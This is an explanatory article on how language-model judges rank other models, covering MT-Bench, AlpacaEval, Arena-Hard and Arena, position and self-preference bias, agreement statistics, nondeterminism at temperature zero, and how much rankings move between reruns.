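# Whether rankings of language models made by a model judge hold across tasks and framings

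## How one language model is used to rank others

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Some are commercial models, available only through the maker's service. Others are open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers set by training that make the model work) anyone can download. People compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2023, many benchmarks have used another language model to do the scoring, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge compares or grades the ranked models' answers, and a formula turns its decisions into a list. OpenAI's GPT-4 was usually at the top of the early lists, often with its predecessor GPT-3.5 not far below.

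Such a ranking comes from one set of questions, one judge with one set of instructions, and one of several possible formulas. Changing any of these may or may not change the order of the models.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice question, because the answer is a letter. Open-ended requests are harder to score. MT-Bench, a benchmark from 2023, includes the request "Compose an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii", which many different posts would satisfy. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, and a good post about volcanoes may share very few with a good post about beaches. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, judged such measures ineffective for questions of this kind. Adding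 more reference answers helps little, because nobody can collect enough to cover every valid reply.

People can tell a good blog post from a bad one, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions. A year later, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) got 1,000 decisions from a model for about $20.

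The case for using a model judge instead of more expensive human raters rests on how often the two agree. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 and a human expert both named a winner on MT-Bench, they named the same one 85% of the time. Two human experts did so 81% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and people was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other, but fell to about 70% when the models were nearly equal.

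### One comparison, step by step

Li and colleagues print one comparison in full. A user had asked for a melody in the style of a folk tune, written in ABC notation, which represents music with letters and numbers. GPT-4 produced a tune in G major, and GPT-3.5 produced a simpler one in C major. The judge received the request, the two tunes labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and a set of standing instructions. It had to write its own answer first, compare both tunes with that answer, and correct any mistakes. It then had to consider whether each reply was helpful, relevant and concise, and after that, if the request called for it, how creative each one was. The judge had to finish with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better.

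The judge wrote its own tune in D major and noted that A's melody had the two-part form usual in folk music, while B's did not. Its verdict (its decision on a single item) was "slightly better" for A.

The judge next compares the same two tunes in the opposite order, for a reason explained below. The procedure then repeats both comparisons for 499 other requests, which gives GPT-3.5 a total of 1,000 verdicts. All of them are against an early version of GPT-4, which serves as the baseline model, the fixed opponent for every ranked model. A formula combines the 1,000 verdicts into one number, the aggregate score, and sorting the models by that score produces the ranking.

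The folk tune is an example of pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. With either method, the judge can also be given a reference answer to check against, which is called reference-guided grading.

If every model is compared with every other, nine models make 36 pairs and fifty make 1,225, which is one reason to use a fixed baseline. Grading needs only one pass per model, but Zheng and colleagues warned that grades may miss small differences between two answers and probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge is replaced. Reference answers matter most in mathematics. On ten maths problems, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases under the standard instructions. This fell to 6 when it was told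 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given that solution as the reference. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged, so its errors came less from poor arithmetic than from seeing the wrong answers.

### Four benchmarks

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and humanities/social science. For example, one question asks for a post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The usual version uses single-answer grading, in which GPT-4 marks each turn from 1 to 10 and a model's score is the average of its 160 marks. A model's result in any one category depends on only ten questions.

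AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The ranked model and a baseline model both respond to each instruction, and the judge outputs a probability that the ranked model's response is better. The baseline was at first text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but version 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo (*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge in that version, so every ranked model is compared with answers the judge itself wrote. A later correction of the score for answer length kept the same baseline and judge.

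For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues wanted prompts difficult enough to distinguish between models. They began with 200,000 prompts from real users, removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics to make the final set of 500. Most of these are technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo, which helped select the prompts, is also the default judge of the answers.

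Those 200,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website renamed Arena in January 2026, where people do the judging. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of scores because thousands of strangers would never apply one scoring scheme in the same way. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that it had more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

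Arena matters for the other three because their makers compare their results with it. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard". It is the largest public record of human preferences, though voters on the internet may well reward polish over accuracy. Arena no longer relies only on votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a newer leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that uses records of their behaviour. Since October 2026, one of that leaderboard's scores has used a model judge to decide whether a command failed because of the agent's mistake.

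### Position bias and the swap

The judge received the folk tunes twice because of position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first, and both times its stated reasons were that the answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

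"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured how often a judge's verdict depends on the order in which it sees two answers. GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, to produce pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 then judged every pair in both orders. It kept its verdict for 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first for 30%, and favoured whichever came second for 5%. As judges, GPT-3.5 kept its verdict for 46% of the pairs and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, for only 24%.

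This test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and an ideal judge would have declared a tie both times. With answers from different models, GPT-4 was more consistent when the gap in quality was wide. After the answers were swapped, it kept 99% of its verdicts between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but only 68% between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Verdicts stayed the same in 86% of cases in mathematics and coding and in 36% in the humanities, although a verdict on a maths problem can be wrong both times. In a ranking, the position of the answers therefore most affects the order of neighbouring models, because they are similar in quality.

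The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie. Arena-Hard also uses both orders but includes both verdicts in the score. AlpacaEval chooses the order at random for each instruction, which needs only one judgment per pair and gives neither model a lasting advantage over hundreds of instructions. These methods stop position bias from favouring one model, but they don't make the judge better at telling two close answers apart.

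Human voters sometimes favour an answer because of its position too. In May 2026 Arena reported that people favoured the left-hand answer in a new type of comparison that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat, and it added a term to its formula to account for this.

### From verdicts to places

The simplest aggregate score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually worth half a win:

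win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities of preferring the model's output instead of counting wins, but the result can still be interpreted as a win rate. A baseline model compared with itself scores 50%. If a model scores 30% against the baseline, the baseline scores 70% against the model.

A win rate depends on the opponent, which is no problem as long as everyone faces the same one. On Arena they do not: a model that happens to meet weak rivals would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every model a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

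P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four. Each result gives odds of 3 to 1, and the formula multiplies them to predict that A will beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This is very useful when it holds, but the formula assumes that all models lie on one line from weak to strong, so it cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

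Arena's *FAQ* compares the system to the Elo ratings of chess players, and Arena publishes models' strengths as scores on a similar scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points on that scale means odds of about 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time. Chiang and colleagues give each model a rank of one plus the number of models that are better. Because scores have a margin of error, a model counts as better only if its whole margin lies above the other's, so several models can share a rank.

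Two further formulas measure agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters who judge the same items, say a judge and a person:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. If two raters both pick the first answer 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of items when ties were included. Raters choosing at random among three verdicts would agree on 33%, and with that as the chance level, kappa is about 0.49. Two human experts agreed with each other on 63% of items, which gives a kappa of about 0.45.

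Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models. It takes every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in a different order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Nine models form 36 pairs. If 2 pairs are in a different order, tau is (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89. With 6 such pairs it is 0.67, and with 15 it is 0.17, which means the two rankings are only weakly related. If the top model drops to third place and the others keep their order, 2 pairs change. If it drops to seventh, 6 pairs change. Tau weights all pairs equally, so swapping the top two models lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two.

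For 20 models, Li and colleagues report a tau with Arena's human ranking of 0.80 for Arena-Hard, 0.78 for the length-corrected AlpacaEval and 0.64 for MT-Bench. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if there are no ties, Arena-Hard orders about 19 pairs (10%) differently from the human ranking, AlpacaEval about 21 and MT-Bench about 34.

### What can change, and what a change would mean

Some studies in this field rank models by the answers they write, while others rank judges by how often their verdicts match those of people or a known correct answer. GPT-4's 65% in the swap test measures its performance as a judge, not how well it writes. GPT-3.5 appears in the same paper as a ranked model, as a judge, and as the source of the answers for the swap test. A claim that some model "comes first" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the model was ranked as a writer or as a judge.

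For a ranking of models, the question of whether it holds breaks up into five, according to what someone changes.

| Change | What stays the same | What a different order would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A new run | Everything | Chance in the answers or in the verdicts |
| New wording, in the judge's instructions or in the questions | The models, the judge and what the questions ask for | Sensitivity to framing, the way a request is put |
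| A new formula | Every single verdict | A choice made in the arithmetic, such as how to count ties |
| A new judge | The questions and the answers | Preferences of the judge, including any for its own answers |
| A new task | The models | Abilities that the first task did not call on |

Repeating an evaluation and averaging the results reduces random variation but does not remove a judge's consistent preferences. For example, a judge that always favours the longer answer will rank the same answers in the same order each time.

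## Which models led the early rankings, and by how much

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues put the benchmark's 80 questions to three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) and three open-weight models with 13 billion weights each (LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B). Researchers had made Alpaca and Vicuna by training LLaMA further, and Vicuna came from Zheng's own group.

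GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 10, and its own answers averaged 8.99, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 7.94, Vicuna-13B at 6.39, Alpaca-13B at 4.53 and LLaMA-13B at 2.61. The paper gives no average for Claude-v1 and shows its results only in charts. GPT-4's lead of 1.05 points over GPT-3.5 is the smallest gap between adjacent models, though the scale may understate it, because a good answer and a better one can both receive the maximum grade of 10.

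One exchange illustrates the low scores. The models were asked what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave "increasing the money supply" as its first example and repeated it, slightly extended, as its second and third. Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Even a crude judge could tell which answer was better. LLaMA-13B was likely to finish last in a test of conversation because it was a base model, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions.

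### The order held in every category, but the distances did not

The paper also reports how often four of the models won against the other five in each category, without specifying whose verdicts it counted. The rows below are ordered from GPT-4's largest lead over GPT-3.5 to its smallest.

| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 76.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 6.8% |
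| Humanities/social science | 72.2% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 10.1% |
| Information extraction | 66.2% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 9.3% |
| Reasoning | 49.3% | 32.6% | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Writing | 61.2% | 50.9% | 39.7% | 15.1% |
| Roleplay | 67.9% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics | 66.1% | 63.8% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| Coding | 56.3% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

GPT-4 comes first, GPT-3.5 second, Vicuna third and LLaMA fourth in all eight rows, which is fairly strong evidence for the order of these four. The gaps are less consistent, since GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 24 points in science and by barely one in coding.

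These win rates give no credit for a tie, which most benchmarks would count as half a win. This follows from the totals. If ties counted as half, the rates of all six models in a category would add up to 300%. In reasoning, the four listed models add up to about 110%, which would leave 190% for Claude-v1 and Alpaca-13B, but two models that also play each other can reach at most 180%. Many of GPT-4's comparisons in reasoning must therefore have been ties, so its 49.3% win rate does not mean that it lost the other half.

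Ties also help to explain why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had nearly equal win rates in coding and mathematics. According to Zheng and colleagues, both models failed some of the hard questions, and neither gets a win when both are wrong. Each win rate is also an average over five opponents, four of which the two models share. If both models beat Alpaca and LLaMA nearly every time, their averages will be similar even if one usually beats the other. When the researchers compared the two directly, GPT-4 was still clearly better. The coding win rates of 56.3% and 55.0% are therefore poor evidence that GPT-3.5 could code as well as GPT-4, and a difference of 1.3 points would mean little anyway with only ten questions in the category.

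Vicuna-13B's results are more uneven. It came within about six points of GPT-3.5 in both the humanities and science, but in mathematics it won only 18.0% of its comparisons, while GPT-3.5 won 63.8%. One possible reason is that a judge can more easily miss gaps in knowledge in a fluent, well-organised essay than a wrong number in mathematics. Vicuna's overall score of 6.39 does not show this difference between subjects. A user could reasonably have treated the two models as near equals for help with a history essay, but not for help with algebra.

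### How far people agreed with the judge

A model's lead on a judge's scale matters only if people would also see it. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 human experts, who each judged at least 20 questions and voted after both turns, for a total of about 3,000 votes. Six models make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on 80 two-turn questions gives 2,400 comparisons, so each comparison received little more than one human vote on average.

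In the study's best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude comparisons where either judge didn't pick a clear winner. For the opening turns, this excludes 484 of 1,343 votes, more than a third. With those votes included, agreement between GPT-4 and the experts falls to 66%. The published figures imply that they agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes. GPT-4 and the experts mostly chose the same winner when both chose one, but they often disagreed about whether there was a winner.

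The comparison of 85% with 81% also makes GPT-4 look better than it was. Suppose three people vote on a question, two for answer A and one for answer B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so agreement among the people is one third. If GPT-4 picks A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues explain this and suggest a ceiling for any judge, which is how often a single expert agrees with the majority of experts. For opening turns, the ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them, so GPT-4 was 5 points below it without ties and 15 points below it with them.

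Experts who disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its explanation. They called its judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something the experts had missed, or they may just have been persuasive, and this test cannot separate the two.

The averages of 8.99 and 7.94 come from grading single answers, while the 66% comes from pairwise comparison. If the answer with the higher grade wins each pair instead, agreement with the experts is still 85% excluding ties, but only 60% including them. Grading produces more ties because two answers often receive the same mark.

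### Why a large gap is easier to trust

Even with ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

A mild bias in the judge can reverse the ranking of two close models. For example, people might prefer model A on 55 of 100 questions and model B on 45, while the judge disagrees with them on 30. If 15 of the disagreements favor each model, A still wins by 55 to 45. But if the judge is mildly biased toward something B does, such as writing longer answers, 20 of the 30 might favor B and 10 favor A, and B would win by 55 to 45.

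If model A is much stronger than model B, people might prefer A on 95 of 100 questions, and the judge might disagree with them on 3. Even if all three disagreements favor B, A still wins 92 to 8. With so few disagreements, the judge's preferences can't change the order.

LLaMA-13B's last place in 2023 is about as reliable as a model judge's ranking can be. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also looks solid, since it appears in every category and in direct comparison. Ranking GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1 would be much harder to defend, because GPT-4 so often changed its judgment on that pair when the order of the answers was swapped.

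### Other rankings of 2023 and 2024

For a second, broader comparison in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena. The votes covered the six models from MT-Bench and three more small open-weight ones, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and Dolly-12B. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude then each judged the same answers.

Win rates under all three judges closely followed those from the human votes, although GPT-4 rated its own answers somewhat more highly than people did. Where judge and voter both named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4's advantage as a judge came largely from naming a winner more often. It and the voter both did so on 1,944 items, compared with 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude. The broad order of models in 2023 therefore did not depend on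 using GPT-4 as the judge.

Human votes collected since then also support that order. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 428 models in its ranking for everyday chat. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 is 308th, a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024 is 347th, Vicuna-13B is 394th, Alpaca-13B is 417th and LLaMA-13B is 427th. GPT-4's grades on 80 questions had put these five in the same order. Arena's ranking does not include Claude-v1, so it cannot be used to check which model deserved second place.

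In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used the 500 Arena-Hard prompts to rank models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, where the researchers worked. They kept the benchmark's original instructions and compared two judges, GPT-4 and a panel of three smaller models. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena's voters ranked it fourth. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4's preference for answers from its own family. Kendall's tau between GPT-4's ranking and the voters' was 0.67. For nine models, that would mean the two rankings order 6 of the 36 pairs differently.

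GPT-3.5, which was second in 2023, had fallen much further. On Arena's current list, which is based on users' votes, it is near the bottom of the models that Verga and colleagues compared. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024, is 269th, above the original GPT-4. Two smaller Claude 3 models, Mistral Large, and Cohere's open-weight Command R+ and Command R rank between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Only Mistral Medium ranks below GPT-3.5, by four places. Some models with adjacent ranks are probably too close to separate. GPT-3.5's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was also low.

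GPT-4's lead in 2023 was therefore fairly general, holding across two sets of questions, three model judges and human voters. The finding that GPT-3.5 came close behind applied only to a field of three commercial models and open-weight models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and it lasted about a year. Open-weight models well below that size have since overtaken GPT-4 itself. For example, Google's Gemma 3 4B, with about 4 billion weights, is now twelve places above the original GPT-4 on Arena.

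### The leaders in late 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena's chat ranking with 1,527 points. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings, gives a margin of error of 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5 for Gemini 4 Argon in second place, and their score ranges overlap. Anthropic models hold fifth to tenth place, with only 6 points between fifth and tenth. The top 15 models all come from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and OpenAI no longer has a model among them.

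Different models lead on other tasks. In web development, where people vote on working web pages, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (1,822 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1,820) are effectively tied for first, and the best OpenAI model is sixth. Claude Fable 5.2 also leads the agent ranking, with an overall score of 27.4% against 19.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

People's votes decide the chat and web rankings, but not the agent ranking. When Arena added a model judge and a new scoring rule to one of the agent ranking's measures in October 2026, many models' results on that measure changed.

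The leading chat models are now so close that it is harder than it was in 2023 to know how a model judge would order them. The first and tenth models in the chat ranking are 26 points apart, so the first should win about 54% of votes when the two are compared. In 2023, GPT-4 and people agreed only about 70% of the time on pairs that close. Newer judges may do better, but a small bias would still be enough to rearrange the whole top ten.

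The gap between commercial and open-weight models depends on the task. The highest-ranked Chinese model in chat is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reports that Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts its size at 2.8 trillion weights, more than 200 times that of Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model from 2023.

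Kimi K3 is 39 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so voters should prefer Gemini about 56% of the time. Below the top ten, IT之家 lists only Chinese models, so an open-weight model from another country could rank above Kimi K3. The gap between Gemini and the best open-weight model is therefore at most 39 points. In web development, Kimi K3 has 1,658 points, 164 behind the leader, so voters should prefer the leader about 72% of the time. The best open-weight model could be closer than that if one of the models above Kimi K3 is also open-weight.

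Four months earlier there was hardly any gap in web development. In mid-July, before Moonshot had released the weights, IT之家 reported that Kimi K3 was first in the web development ranking and in the top ten for chat. By 3 August, IT之家 reported that it was 29 points behind the leader in web development and 24 behind in chat. Since then, its chat score has barely moved, from 1,485 to 1,488, and its web development score has fallen by 18 points. The gap grew mostly because of new commercial models, which raised the top score in web development by 117 points between August and the end of November.

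## How much a ranking moves when the same evaluation is repeated

Showing that a new judge or new wording changed a ranking requires knowing how much the ranking would have moved anyway. The basic check is to give the same judge the same answers and instructions again and measure the share of verdicts that change, which is called the test-retest disagreement.

### Why a judge can change its verdict at temperature zero

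A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

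A language model often doesn't give the same answer when the same request is repeated, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that an open-weight Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, after which 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

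The cause was rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. If it keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see. When the engineers switched to software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

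Differences this small matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices at 32,640 steps when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, all among the 4% where the two best tokens were almost tied. Nothing changed when they repeated the run without batches. A judge usually writes an explanation before its verdict, so one different early token could lead to a different argument and a different winner.

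*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature 0 also differed with the type and number of graphics processors. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all of this variation.

Users of a commercial judge don't control the machines it runs on, as the researchers in these tests did, so for them the cause remains a hypothesis. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three possible causes: batch sizes change, models that send each token through only some of their parts may choose those parts differently when other requests are present, and providers move requests between different hardware.

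In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of server load by running an open-weight judge on their own server, with software designed to keep batch size from affecting the output. The judge repeatedly ranked ten solutions to a problem. Even on a quiet server, the software did not make the rankings perfectly repeatable: 98.7% matched exactly, and only 89.3% did with eight other streams of requests running. A busy server is therefore enough to make a judge about as unstable as the commercial services they tested, though this doesn't prove that load causes the instability in those services.

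### How often verdicts change

A judge's consistency depends heavily on temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that judges in earlier studies repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two small OpenAI judges 29 pairs of deliberately close answers, 50 times each. At temperature 1, with the order of the answers changing at random, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Test-retest disagreement is higher for the same verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable with these percentages. If 10% of verdicts go against the majority, two runs picked at random disagree 18% of the time. At temperature 1, a majority vote needed 11 repeats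 to match the 50-repeat result 95% of the time.

Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, studied how noise in single verdicts affects whole rankings. The study ranked ten models: three versions of Gemini 2.5, three Claude models, two open-weight Llama models and two open-weight Qwen models. Each model answered the questions of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard once. Four judges, run on Google's cloud service at temperature 0, then judged those answers ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge.

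The table shows how often the same judge gave different results in two runs. MT-Bench uses grades, so for that benchmark Ayyagari compared the models in pairs and counted how often the higher-graded model on an opening question changed between runs, including changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
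| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

Gemini's 4.94% disagreement rate between runs on Arena-Hard came from a small share of the comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that changed between runs.

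Haiku may be less steady than it looks, because a cloud service can store a reply and return it when the same request arrives again. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this, so all the rates in the table are minimums, and stored replies may explain part of the gap between Haiku and the others. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the service permits, which could have made it more or less stable than usual.

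Newer judges also differ in how consistently they grade. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 for agreement with its own earlier grades, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.877.

### Why rankings move less than verdicts

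With Gemini as the judge, the same model came first in all ten runs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the top three and top five always contained the same models. No model's win rate against the baseline crossed 50% either.

The individual changes mostly cancel out. A disagreement of 5.29% means that about 43 of a model's 805 AlpacaEval verdicts differ between two runs, but some of them turn losses into wins and others turn wins into losses. The size of what remains is easy to estimate if every verdict is a win or a loss. When a judge picks a model with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. The standard deviation of the win rate from run to run is then

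√(0.0529 / 2 / 805) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

Noise of this size can reverse a lead of 0.3 points, but not one of five points. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%. The difference between two win rates varies by about 0.8 points from run to run, so Llama 3.3 70B should come out ahead in a little over a third of runs. With Gemini as the judge, it did so in 4 runs out of 10.

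Noisier judges' rankings changed more between runs. On Arena-Hard, the set of three models Sonnet 4.5 ranked highest differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, because its fifth and sixth models were nearly tied and a handful of changed verdicts could swap them. Each judge's first-place model stayed the same across its reruns.

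Kendall's tau between two Arena-Hard runs of the same judge averaged from 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.98 for Haiku. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a typical rerun reversed at most about two pairs. The two runs that agreed least had a tau of 0.69, which means about seven reversed pairs.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar pattern when GPT-4o mini judged 200 items per task ten times. The noise was small compared with the gap between strong and weak models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. The paper recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

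### The uncertainty that reruns cannot remove

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of all the prompts its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would have suited some models better. Rerunning the judge doesn't remove this effect, because every run uses the same prompts.

The two Llama models show how much it matters. For a win rate of 39.6% on 805 prompts, the standard error is √(0.396 × 0.604 / 805), or about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives:

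- Llama 4 Maverick: 39.6%, with an interval from 36.2% to 43.0%
- Llama 3.3 70B: 39.3%, with an interval from 35.9% to 42.7%

These intervals overlap almost completely, but overlap is only a rough guide because both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. An interval for the difference between the models is a better test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maverick wins and Llama 3.3 loses on 101 prompts, the reverse happens on 99, and the verdicts match on the remaining 605. Maverick then leads by two prompts, or 0.25 points, with a standard error of √200 / 805, or about 1.8 points. The interval for the lead runs from −3.2 to +3.7 points, so either model could be better. Confirming such a small lead would take about 150,000 prompts.

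Repeating the evaluation barely reduces the uncertainty in a model's win rate. Averaging ten runs reduces the judge's noise in one model's win rate from 0.6 points to 0.2, but the interval around Maverick's 39.6% win rate narrows only from ±3.4 points to ±3.2. Further runs would not visibly narrow the interval, but using four times as many prompts would halve it.

Ayyagari separated the two sources of uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. In each of 20,000 rounds, a computer drew a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, picked one of the ten runs for each prompt, and recalculated the scores. Ayyagari counted two neighbouring models as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the rounds.

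With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and 4 of the 9 on AlpacaEval were indistinguishable. Varying only the prompts gave the same counts, while varying only the runs gave 3 and 2. Across all the judges, between 2 and 7 pairs were indistinguishable, and the judge's noise added at most one pair to those already indistinguishable because of the choice of prompts. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore leave nearly as many pairs indistinguishable. The counts also depend on the models, since ten models of more widely spaced ability would be easier to separate.

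Ayyagari concludes that, for models like these, a lead of less than 3 points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 points on MT-Bench is too small to support a claim. GPT-4's 1.05-point lead over GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench in 2023 was about five times the MT-Bench threshold.

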